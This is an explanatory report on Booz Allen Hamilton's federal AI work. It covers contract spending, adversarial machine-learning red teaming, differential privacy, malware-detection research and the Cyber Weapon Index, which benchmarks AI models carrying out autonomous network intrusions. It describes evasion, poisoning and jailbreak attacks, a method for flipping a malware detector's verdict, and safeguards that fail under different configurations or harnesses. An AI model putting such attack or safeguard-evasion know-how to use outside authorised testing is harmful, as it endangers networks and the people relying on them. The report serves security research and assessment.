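# Booz Allen Hamilton's AI security, assurance and red-teaming work for the US government

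## What is Booz Allen Hamilton, and how much federal AI work does it do?

Booz Allen Hamilton is a government contractor based in McLean, Virginia. It sells software, engineering, cyber defense and technical staff, almost entirely to the US federal government, and over the past decade it has become one of the government's main suppliers of artificial intelligence (AI). Part of its AI business is security work. Its staff attack AI systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses (red teaming), gather evidence that a system is reliable enough for its intended use (assurance), and defend networks against intruders who use AI. Many of the customers are military or intelligence agencies, so much of the work is secret, and much of the public information about it comes from Booz Allen itself.

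Booz Allen Hamilton was founded in 1914 and spent most of its history as a management consultancy. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), it moved heavily into national security after September 11, 2001, and spun off its global commercial business in 2008. It now calls itself an "advanced technology company". Revenue in the year to March 2026 was $11.2 billion, and "substantially all" of it came from US government contracts. Customers include all six branches of the military, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The largest civilian customer is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounted for 10% of revenue. About 77% of employees report holding a security clearance. Their clearances are a large part of what the firm sells, since a new competitor cannot hire a cleared workforce quickly.

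The company has shrunk a little since then. Booz Allen's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter ending June 30, 2026, lists about 30,900 employees and quarterly revenue of $2.8 billion, 72% of it from national security customers and 28% from civil and commercial ones. The federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, as *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported, so Booz Allen's website now often uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to say "AI".

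### Ceilings, orders and money

Most of the dollar figures attached to federal AI contracts are upper limits, though readers can easily mistake them for payments. An agency usually starts with a broad ordering contract, called an IDIQ (indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity), which it may award to one firm or several. The agency then issues a task order for each particular job. Firms on a shared contract compete for each order, so a place on the contract doesn't guarantee any work. An order or contract typically has a ceiling, which is the most the government may spend on it. An obligation is the money an agency has legally committed so far, which can stay far below the ceiling for years or permanently.

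Booz Allen earned about 84% of its fiscal 2026 revenue from 2,426 task orders of this kind. The largest brought in roughly 4% of revenue, so the company does not depend on any single AI program. Its backlog, the value of work under contract but not yet done, was $38.2 billion in March 2026, but the government had funded only $4.3 billion of it. Another $23.7 billion consisted of options that customers may never exercise.

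### From data science to language models

Booz Allen's AI practice grew out of data science. In 2013 the company published *The Field Guide to Data Science*, a free handbook for managers and analysts, with a second edition in 2015. In 2014 it started the Data Science Bowl with Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants in the first contest sorted images of plankton, and later contests covered heart disease, lung cancer and the detection of cell nuclei. The contest ran five times, the last in 2019. Both projects were advertising and recruitment as much as research, though the medical contests produced usable public datasets. Calderone (2025), the company's former finance chief, writes in *Accelerating Mission Outcomes* that it began preparing for AI in 2014.

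Turning this expertise into products went less smoothly. In 2019, Booz Allen launched Modzy, a platform on which an organization could deploy ready-made AI models and monitor them in use. The firm later separated Modzy into an independent company. By contrast, it publicly released the code for aiSSEMBLE, a framework that generates much of the routine software around a machine-learning project from a description of what the project needs, so engineers do not have to rebuild that software for every client.

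In 2024 Booz Allen ran a large language model aboard the International Space Station, on a computer supplied by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It was meant to let astronauts search technical manuals by asking questions, without waiting for a link to Earth. A second trial in 2025, "Space Llama", used Meta's openly available Llama model and NVIDIA hardware. Both were demonstrations with a commercial purpose on Earth, since a model that works on a space station with a poor connection might also work on a ship or at a remote base.

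VoLT (Velocity, Leadership and Technology) is Booz Allen's corporate strategy. The company still organizes its plans around it, and the current version includes putting AI "into every customer environment", buying companies to enter markets faster, and developing products jointly with commercial technology firms. In practice, Booz Allen is trying to earn more from products and results and less from hours of labor, but cost-reimbursable and hourly contracts still brought in 81% of revenue in fiscal 2026.

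### The Joint AI Center order

A May 2020 contract established Booz Allen as a big AI supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, announced a five-year, $800 million task order for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office. Some accounts date the award to 2021 because it fell in the company's fiscal year 2021, which began in April 2020. The order covered labeling, managing and conditioning data, developing AI products, and moving those products into programs and systems the military already used. Its stated aim was to embed AI in analysis and decision-making "at all tiers" of Defense Department operations.

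*The Pentagon's $800M Effort to Embed AI In Decisions in 'All Tiers'* quoted Colonel Brad Boyd, the officer in charge of the center's joint warfighting work, who described Booz Allen as the primary integrator. The center explained that it had 172 people and did not want to manage some 50 contracts for data labeling and similar services, so it hired one company to manage them. A sizable share of the money would therefore have passed through Booz Allen to other firms.

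It is harder to establish how much the government obligated under the order, because the announcement gave only the term and the ceiling. Indirect evidence suggests the sum was substantial. In *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, the market-research firm Deltek (2025) attributed a peak in federal AI spending in fiscal 2023 partly to additional task orders under the center's Warfighter Decision Support programs, which appear to be the same line of work. The full $800 million, spread evenly over five years, would be $160 million a year, or about 9% of the average annual AI obligations Deltek counted. The Pentagon folded the center into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022.

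### Is it the government's largest AI supplier?

Booz Allen describes itself to investors as "the federal government's largest AI provider with approximately 400 active AI projects". The number of projects doesn't show that it is the largest, because a project may be a small pilot or a program worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's quarterly report is little help in checking the claim, because its revenue tables are split by type of contract, type of customer, and whether Booz Allen was the lead contractor, with no line for AI.

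Deltek's market research is better evidence. Booz Allen says that Deltek's report on the federal AI market for 2026 to 2028 ranked it first in AI-related contract obligations for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and that it worked for seven departments, more than any other leading contractor. Obligations are a sensible measure because they are committed money. But the ranking became public through Booz Allen itself. Deltek's free summary puts the market at $5.6 billion over the three years but does not rank the vendors, so an outsider cannot see how far ahead Booz Allen was or who came second.

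The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a separate count that used different rules. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. These contracts had $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion. In a companion article, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza named, without ranking them, five examples of the large firms that now dominate total contract value: Palantir, a data-analysis company; MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centers; ECS Federal, a technology contractor; Booz Allen; and SAIC, a contractor similar to Booz Allen. Leidos, another large rival, is not among the five, but its absence from a list of examples is weak evidence that it trails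 them.

| | Deltek | Denford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | AI-related obligations to lead contractors | New contracts with "AI" in the description |
| Period | October 2021 to September 2024 | September 2023 to March 2026 |
| Obligated | $5.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | None given | $91.8 billion |
| Defense share | 72% of obligations | 98.9% of potential value |
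| Booz Allen's place | First, by the company's account | One of five large firms named |

The two periods overlap by only about a year, and federal AI contracting grew enormously between them. Both counts could be right if a company led in 2023 and lost the lead by 2026. Whether a count uses obligations or potential value may matter even more. In the Brookings data, agencies had committed less than eight cents for every dollar of potential value, so one very large ordering contract can raise a firm's ranking before it has done much work.

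Estimates of federal AI spending also depend on what counts as an AI contract. A search for "AI" in contract descriptions will miss a logistics system that uses a machine-learning model if the official who wrote the description didn't mention the model. It will also count the whole value of a general technology contract that mentions AI in passing. These choices have a large effect on the totals. The 2024 edition of the Brookings series, which added contracts from January 2022 to September 2023, put obligations at $675 million. Deltek's figures for fiscal 2022 to 2024 average nearly $1.9 billion a year. At least one of these estimates, and possibly both, is a poor guide to what the government spent on AI.

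Any such table also leaves out classified contracts, because public procurement data exclude them. That omission must matter for a company with Booz Allen's customers, though it matters for Palantir and Leidos too. The obligations it counts for lead contractors also include money they pass on to subcontractors. Subcontractors' services produced 26% of Booz Allen's revenue in fiscal 2026, and the Joint AI Center order was designed around subcontractors.

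Booz Allen's claim to be the largest federal AI supplier is probably right for fiscal 2022 to 2024 by Deltek's measure, but it is much less certain for late 2026. It is safer to conclude that the company is one of the handful of largest suppliers, and the Brookings researchers, who have no stake in the ranking, agree with the company on this.

### Partners and leadership

Booz Allen adapts other companies' AI models for government use, so its relations with the model makers matter. On June 29, 2026, it announced a partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Lyons-Burt (2026) reports in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* that Booz Allen's engineers get more insight into OpenAI's product plans, along with technical support and specialized training. OpenAI gets feedback from people who use its models in defense and intelligence settings, which it would struggle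 to get otherwise. The partnership gives Booz Allen little that its competitors lack, since OpenAI had already partnered with Leidos in January and Accenture Federal Services in May.

Less is public about Booz Allen's other relationships. Calderone named NVIDIA, Meta and the data company Databricks as firms it had worked with, but didn't describe the terms. The space station trial is the clearest joint project with Meta and NVIDIA. Booz Allen also buys stakes in start-ups, including some in AI security, through Booz Allen Ventures.

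Horacio Rozanski has been Booz Allen's chief executive since 2015, and Kristine Martin Anderson, the chief operating officer, also became president in May 2026. None of the company's eight listed executive officers has AI in their title. Three of them run the civil, defense and national security sectors, and the firm operates as a single profit center, so senior responsibility for AI is spread across the business. Bryce Pippert, an executive vice president, leads ventures and partnerships and spoke for the company on the OpenAI deal.

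### The 2025 spending review and after

Booz Allen's dependence on the federal government hurt its business in 2025. Early that year GSA, working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, told agencies to review their contracts with the ten highest-paid consulting firms, including Booz Allen, and to justify any contracts they wanted to keep. Booz Allen acknowledges that agencies reduced or canceled some of its contracts as a result of federal spending reviews, and renegotiated prices on others before agreeing to extend them. Its annual report doesn't give a total for these losses. The Treasury's later cancellation of its Booz Allen contracts was a separate matter.

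The firm announced about 2,500 job cuts in May 2025. By September, according to 24/7 Wall St., it had roughly 32,500 employees, down from 35,800 a year earlier, and had incurred $14 million in severance-related costs. In June 2026 it had 30,900 employees, about 14% fewer than in September 2024. Some employees will have left voluntarily, so layoffs don't account for the whole decline, and DOGE may not have caused all of the layoffs.

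Booz Allen's revenue fell by $763 million, or 6.4%, in fiscal 2026, which Quartz (2026) called the company's sharpest annual drop in recent memory. The finance chief put the full-year effect of the autumn 2025 government shutdown at only $50 million, GovCon Wire reported. A one-time accounting gain had also raised the previous year's revenue by more than $110 million. Booz Allen attributes the remaining drop of roughly $600 million mainly to slow procurement and funding, but does not separate canceled contracts from new ones that agencies were late to sign.

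The decline was mostly in civil work. In the quarter to December 2025, civil business was down about 28% from a year earlier, according to MarketBeat's *Booz Allen Hamilton Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and the company finished a program to cut its yearly costs by about $150 million. In the June 2026 quarter, civil and commercial revenue was still down 16% from a year earlier, while national security revenue was up 1%. The most recent results show total revenue still falling, but more slowly. It was $2.78 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Ryder's *Booz Allen Hamilton (NYSE:BAH) Posts Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.28 EPS* (2026), down from $2.89 billion a year earlier, according to AP's *Booz Allen* (2025).

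## How does Booz Allen test and protect AI systems?

Ordinary cybersecurity protects the computers and networks that an AI system runs on. Booz Allen's AI security team also deals with attacks on the model itself, a field known as adversarial machine learning. Booz Allen's *AI Security Engineer*, a job advertisement, lists four risks that the team works on:

- In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misreads it. A small sticker on a stop sign, for example, might cause a self-driving car to keep going.
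- In data poisoning, someone tampers with the data a model learns from. An employee involved in fraud could delete the records that a regulator's model needs in order to recognize that kind of fraud.
- In a privacy attack, someone uses a model to recover information about its training data, or copies the model itself. An attacker might work out that a patient's record was in the data behind a medical model, and so learn that the patient has the disease under study.
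- Misuse of a language model means getting around its instructions or safety controls, for example by wording a request so that a chatbot explains how to build a bomb.

Booz Allen's *Securing AI* (2024), a guide for clients, also covers malicious code hidden in model files. An engineer who downloads a free model may install malware with it. The firm recommends special scanners because ordinary ones don't suit these file formats. According to the guide, no catastrophic attack on an AI system had yet occurred, but some had been expensive, including one in which two people in Shanghai fooled a government facial recognition system and stole $77 million.

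### From requirements to monitoring

Booz Allen's security engineers first establish what a client's system does and what data it uses. They then write a threat model, which describes the likely attackers, what they know and what they could damage. Matt Keating, who leads the practice, said in a team profile by Booz Allen (2023) that this keeps the work focused on the most probable or most damaging attacks.

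The red team then attacks the model in a simulated environment. According to *Super Intelligence Security*, Booz Allen's page on these services, testers use both general and custom-built tools and try to measure how much the model can withstand. In one of the firm's research projects, which gives an idea of the method, researchers could submit files to a malware detector and see its verdicts, but knew nothing else about it. By repeatedly narrowing their search, they found 2,048-byte stretches of malicious files that they could alter to change the verdict from "malicious" to "benign".

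The fix depends on the weakness. Engineers may retrain the model, filter the prompts that reach it, or add cryptographic signatures that expose any tampering with the training data. Sometimes changing the system around the model works better. Edward Raff, then the firm's chief scientist, said in the 2023 profile that if people are likely to attack a certain algorithm, "maybe we just don't build an algorithm for that part".

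In slides for a privacy and security course, Booz Allen (2025) recommended monitoring AI systems in use by recording every prompt, response and database query and looking for unusual patterns. These records help investigators, but they also gather sensitive material in one place, so they need protection too. The firm's process then includes patching systems and reassessing risks as new weaknesses are found.

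All of this is Booz Allen's own description. Outsiders can judge the company's methods much better than its results for clients, of which there is little public evidence. The services page names no agency client, and its three case studies are research projects. A press release about the firm's investment in an AI security company mentions Defense Department and intelligence clients only in general terms. Neither gives the number of systems tested or flaws found, or the share of flaws that clients fixed. Secrecy must explain some of these gaps, since the advertised job requires a Top Secret clearance and a polygraph, and no agency wants to publish a list of its weaknesses.

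### How differential privacy works

Booz Allen offers differential privacy as one of its defenses against privacy attacks. The technique adds a measured amount of random noise to a calculation, which mathematically guarantees that the result would look much the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data.

Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra person's record. M is the calculation, including its random noise, and S is any set of results it might produce. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

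Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the result carries no information about the data. As ε grows, one person's record can have a larger effect on the result.

The definition limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a certain patient's record was used. Once the attacker sees the result, by Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the result is with the record as without it. The definition caps that factor at e^ε, so the odds can reach at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε/(1+e^ε).

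This protection makes results less accurate. A standard way to protect a simple count, such as the number of patients with a disease, is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which produces an average error of 1/ε. The table shows both effects.

| ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Average error in one count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2 |

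An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 people, but it would make a count of 15 useless. Privacy loss also grows when an agency publishes many figures about the same people, because the ε values add up. To release 100 counts with a total ε of 1, an agency could give each count an ε of 0.01, but the average error in each would then be 100. Noise added during training to protect privacy usually makes a model less accurate too.

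Booz Allen's researchers have argued that the government should use the technique more. Khanna, McCormick and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, wrote that the 2020 Census was its only prominent federal use. They attributed this to program managers' lack of awareness, the difficulty of applying the technique to large systems and, above all, the absence of official approval, which leads security officers to stick with older and weaker methods. They also acknowledged that the noise affects small communities most, and social scientists often use census data to study these communities.

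Khanna and colleagues went too far in writing that the differential privacy guarantee "cannot be attacked". With an ε of 5, the guarantee still holds but permits near certainty about whether someone's record was used. A programming mistake can also break the guarantee, so Booz Allen's own researchers have built tools to audit private models. Census Bureau staff had already met both problems. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) lists the choice of ε and the shortage of people and tools to check the software among their difficulties.

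Khanna and colleagues also proposed a new use for differential privacy in classified work. Today, anyone who handles a report or model derived from Top Secret data needs a Top Secret clearance, because they might be able to reconstruct the data. The researchers suggested that adding enough noise could let agencies give some of these jobs to people with lower clearances, which could save money. However, differential privacy protects individual records and is not meant to hide patterns across thousands of them. If the secret is a steady rise in flights from one airbase, a differentially private report could still reveal it.

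### Research under Edward Raff

Raff led a team that produced much of Booz Allen's published work in this field, but he has since left. His profile on The Org, an organization-chart website, lists him at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike from 2025, and his 2026 papers also list CrowdStrike as his employer.

One of the team's early projects was MalConv, a malware detector. Antivirus programs had long relied on signatures, hand-written rules that recognize known malware but tend to miss new kinds. Raff, Barker and colleagues instead trained a neural network on the raw bytes of Windows programs, without running the programs or telling the network which features to look for (*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, 2017). The researchers came from Booz Allen, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Laboratory for Physical Sciences and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

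A program can contain millions of bytes, and its author can rearrange its parts without changing what it does. MalConv therefore scans a file in 500-byte blocks with 128 filters and keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs. Raff and colleagues trained it on 400,000 files, half of them malicious, and compared it with a simpler method that looks for telltale short byte sequences. They tested both methods on files from public sources and from an antivirus company, then repeated the experiment with about 2 million training files.

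| Training files | Method | Accuracy, public files | Accuracy, antivirus company's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | MalConv | 88.1% | 89.6% |
| 400,000 | Byte sequences | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| 2 million | MalConv | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 million | Byte sequences | 82.6% | 91.6% |

The training data came from the same antivirus company, so the public files are the better test of whether a method works on unfamiliar material. MalConv did better on the public files, and it improved with more data while the simpler method got worse. MalConv's error rate was still far too high for software that blocks programs automatically. Raff and colleagues thought it could instead rank suspicious files so analysts could look at the worst ones first.

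The team's best-known defense against evasion performed less well. An evasion attack on an image classifier usually relies on the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel affects the classifier's answer, to work out what to change. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) describes BaRT, a system meant to disrupt that calculation. BaRT applied up to 10 randomly chosen alterations from a pool of 25, such as added noise or reduced color precision, to each image before classifying it. The attacker would have to find one change to the image that still fooled the classifier after every possible combination of alterations.

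NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that in the team's tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the protected classifier got 36% of images right under attack, compared with 1.5% for an earlier defense. The protection also reduced accuracy on untouched images from 76% to 65%. The BaRT team had tried to use strong attacks, which took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX machine, and said they looked forward to new attacks.

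Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner developed a stronger attack in 2022. Some of BaRT's alterations have no usable gradient, so the 2019 tests used the gradients of small neural networks trained to imitate them. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that these networks were poor imitations. Each pixel of their output could depend only on pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they couldn't reproduce an operation like cropping, which moves parts of an image much farther.

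Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 88% without an attack and 52% under the 2019 style of attack. When they used exact gradients wherever these existed, accuracy fell to 25%. They then tuned their own version of the defense to be as strong as possible and designed a better attack against it. A standard attack left that version with 71% accuracy, but the new one cut it to 6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. The percentages aren't comparable with those from 2019, because ten categories are much easier than the thousand in ImageNet. Even so, they show that the original tests overstated BaRT's robustness.

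The BaRT researchers helped with the details but could not release their code or trained model, so Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild the defense from its description. This was possible only because the method was public. Outsiders may never try this hard to break a defense that Booz Allen builds for a classified system.

By 2023 Raff doubted that most organizations should use models hardened against attack. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) noted that training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. They also calculated when the protection is worth the lost accuracy. Suppose a normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, every attack on it succeeds, and all mistakes are equally harmful. A robust model is then worth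 using only if its accuracy is at least 95% − (95% × 1%), or 94.05%. That is less than one percentage point below the normal model, even before counting the cost of training.

Raff and colleagues recognized that the answer changes a great deal if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much, the same equation puts the break-even point at about 86%. Their advice was for typical companies, many of which can use simpler precautions, such as signing their data to prevent poisoning. It applies less well to Booz Allen's main customers, since military and intelligence agencies have determined enemies and a successful attack on them could be very damaging.

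The team later returned to malware. Raff and three other Booz Allen researchers helped produce *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which released data on more than 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors. The paper's basic detector caught 94% of malicious files in the main test while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The researchers also set aside 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. The detector's score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 in the main test to 0.572 when it had to distinguish these files from harmless ones.

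Part of that drop is statistical, because the score falls when malicious files are rare. But the detector scored 0.899 on an even smaller set of files from malware families absent from its training data, so rarity can't be the main reason. Malware that evades existing antivirus products also tends to evade a newly trained detector, and a high average score can hide this.

Raff has continued to use this data at CrowdStrike. Raff and Kapoor (2026) used EMBER2024 in *Trouble With Time* to test whether models, including a later version of MalConv, could predict when each file first appeared. None could do so usefully. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) argues that security is a better test of general AI progress than language or images. Neither paper is Booz Allen's work.

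### Assurance and responsible AI

Assurance depends on who is accountable for a system and what happens when it fails, as well as on the weaknesses a red team finds. Booz Allen sums up its approach as "Responsible AI = Ethics + Governance + Safety". Each of the three is a separate duty, since good governance can't make up for an unsafe system.

The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2016, used the formula in its announcement welcoming Booz Allen as a member. Membership gives the firm access to the institute's assessments of organizations, vendors and individual AI systems. In a post about joining, Booz Allen wrote that these assessments all map to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and would provide the "independent benchmarking" that agencies need. The firm has also joined NIST's AI consortium.

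The assessments may well be useful, but Booz Allen has a stake in them because it belongs to the institute and sells services that use the assessments. It has also invested in Credo AI, another member. Membership doesn't show that any Booz Allen system has passed an assessment.

The firm's guidance to clients is more concrete. *Securing AI* says every organization should at least identify and estimate the risks of each AI system, and set rules for who may use it and who is responsible for it. Most should also carry out red teaming and security tests. Other measures depend on where the model came from. A company that only uses a commercial assistant such as Microsoft Copilot mainly needs rules on acceptable use and some monitoring. One that downloads a trained model should scan its files for malware and test it before use, and one that trains the model further should also check the new data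 for tampering. A company that builds its own model should plan for security from the start. The 2025 slides add that clients should keep an inventory of the components in their AI systems, so they can tell which ones a newly discovered flaw affects.

This is sensible advice, and a small agency could follow much of it without hiring a contractor. The guide includes a sample table of what an organization must, should or could do, but Booz Allen warns against treating it as universal.

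### HiddenLayer and other investments

In September 2023, Booz Allen (2023) announced that its venture arm, Booz Allen Ventures, had invested in HiddenLayer, which makes software that protects machine-learning models. The announcement gave no amount. HiddenLayer's software can monitor a model for attacks without access to its raw data or algorithms, which helps when the data are classified or the algorithm belongs to another company. Booz Allen uses it to assess risks, and to detect and respond to attacks on clients' systems.

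Booz Allen has also invested in the AI security company Reality Defender, whose deepfake detection technology it builds into its own products. These investments give the firm early access to specialized tools that would take time to develop itself. Because it owns stakes in the suppliers, Booz Allen may profit both from the work and from any rise in a supplier's value when it recommends one of these products to an agency.

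### Do federal officials trust AI agents?

Many agencies are now trying out AI agents, systems that take actions on their own as well as answering questions. In April 2026 Booz Allen and the research firm Market Connections ran a 14-question online survey about agents for *Velocity*, Booz Allen's magazine. The respondents were "over 100" federal officials involved in IT and cybersecurity decisions. Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 28% were very or extremely confident that their agency could deploy agents securely, and another 50% were moderately confident.

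In its press release, Booz Allen (2026) contrasted the 28% with the 58% whose agencies had deployed or were piloting agents, and described a "growing gap between deployment and trust". One survey can't show that a gap is growing. Most of the 58% were only running pilots, which a careful agency ought to do before trusting a system, and just 7% of respondents reported agents in regular use.

The sample is small, too. Even if Booz Allen had picked 100 officials at random, the margin of error on the 28% would be about nine percentage points, and the published method does not mention random selection. Another consulting firm, EY (2025), found a similar share in its own survey, where 27% of federal respondents were very or extremely confident in managing AI-related cybersecurity risks. EY asked a broader question, so its result only loosely supports Booz Allen's.

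Asked to choose the two things that would most increase their confidence in using more agents, 56% of respondents picked better tools for monitoring agents, 42% picked a proven record in similar government work, and only 20% picked third-party security certification. Some respondents (22%) also said it was unclear who in their agency would be accountable if an agent caused a security incident or an operational failure.

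## What do Booz Allen's tests of AI models as hackers show?

On September 2, 2026, Booz Allen launched the Cyber Weapon Index (CWI), a benchmark of how well an AI model can find software flaws and break into a test network without human help. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports the first results, which cover nine American and nine Chinese models. The firm argues that existing benchmarks mostly measure what a model knows about hacking, whereas a real intruder must also adapt to what it finds and recover from failures.

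### How does the index work?

A model's CWI score is the average of two scores. One, the Vulnerability Research Score (VRS), measures how well the model finds flaws in compiled software, the machine code that a computer runs, without seeing the source code programmers wrote. The VRS is based on two tests, one using a small program in which Booz Allen has planted a flaw and the other using a large software library that contains a real flaw.

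The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far the model gets in an intrusion. A kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, which Booz Allen divides into seven: reconnaissance, initial access, a stable foothold, obtaining credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and taking administrator control of the whole network. The model attempts the intrusion both with a stolen employee credential and from outside without one.

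During the test, the model controls a computer and issues commands one at a time, without a menu of tools or supporting software. Booz Allen uses network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors to work out how far the model got. This is a strength of the method, because a language model's account of its own success may be false.

The CWI is the average of two scores, the VRS and the KCAS. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model scored 74 for finding flaws (VRS) and 86 for the intrusion (KCAS), so its CWI is 80.

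Models with the same CWI can differ widely on the two scores it averages. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both have a CWI of 38. Kimi K3 scored 38 on both halves, but Muse Spark scored 20 for finding flaws and 56 for the intrusion, which makes it more worrying for someone defending an ordinary office network.

### The September ranking

| Rank | Model | Country | VRS | KCAS | CWI | Furthest stage |
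|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | US | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | US | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 39 | 53 | 46 | Other machines |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | 38 | Other machines |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | US | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |
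| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | China | 0 | 9 | 4 | None |

Four models took full control of the network, but Booz Allen says only Mythos did so without a credential. With a credential, Mythos succeeded in every attempt. Every model except Qwen3-Coder at least got into the network.

Booz Allen's results don't fit its conclusion that there was "no substantial differentiation between U.S. and Chinese models". The nine American models had an average CWI of 38, and the nine Chinese models had an average of 19. Part of the difference comes from which models the firm chose, since the Chinese group includes some small ones, but the best American model also scored more than twice as high as the best Chinese one.

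Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a clear gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

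Booz Allen also found that a model's safeguards may hold in one configuration and fail in another, so a refusal in one test does not guarantee a refusal under a different setup.

### What happens when a weaker model gets a harness?

Booz Allen also gave Claude Sonnet, which ranked 15th on its own, an attack harness. A harness is software that connects a model to tools, memory and feedback so that it can stay on a long task. The firm wrote that Sonnet then "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance", but it gave no score and didn't say whether Sonnet had a stolen credential, so it is hard to know how close the two were.

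Even so, the result makes the ranking a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The Next Web, in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, noted that the harness closed a gap of 67 points. Mythos had only 20 points left to gain, so the harness could not have raised every model's score equally and kept the order the same. A bare model's score is better understood as the minimum an attacker could achieve with it. The index is still useful for tracking progress, since each new model gets the same bare setup.

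Booz Allen had not tested Chinese models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with optimized harnesses. It suspects that some of these combinations can already carry out a full attack. An experiment described by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, offers some support. In April 2026, researchers put a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built harness and found ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome. Finding browser flaws is a different task from taking over a network, but the result shows how much a harness can add. Anthropic also expects that the software around a model will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

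Booz Allen (2026) accepted the implication in its press release, stating, "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." The index still ranks models without harnesses.

### Is the six-month forecast coming true?

In September, Booz Allen predicted that most models would be able to complete the full intrusion on their own within six months, or by early March 2027. It published no calculation behind this. The firm presumably meant the newer models that will replace the 18 it had tested, because a released model doesn't improve by itself.

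Booz Allen updated the ranking one week later. According to *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a commentary by a security writer (Sanabria, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in reliably taking full control. The latest update, published on October 28, covers 30 models and ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, after it took full control in every attempt, with and without a credential (Booz Allen, 2026). Three models are now at the top capability level.

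Three out of 30 is 10%, up from about 6% in September. A majority would be 16. The share could be higher if Booz Allen had full access to every model. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack tasks, either because the firm lacked the special accounts that some providers require or because no such access was available, so their results don't show what they could do. AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing American models with safeguards switched off.

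Chinese models have advanced faster than the overall count suggests. The best Chinese intrusion score rose from 47 to 70 in eight weeks, while the best American score was 86. GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 70, runs on a user's own computer, where its developer can't monitor it. American models kept a clear lead in finding flaws.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, on April 7, 2026, so an open-weight model would reach its level between August and November if the same lag held. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

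Several more leading models seem likely to reach full capability by March, possibly including a Chinese one. Booz Allen's forecast that "most" will do so looks too aggressive, unless it counts models with harnesses.

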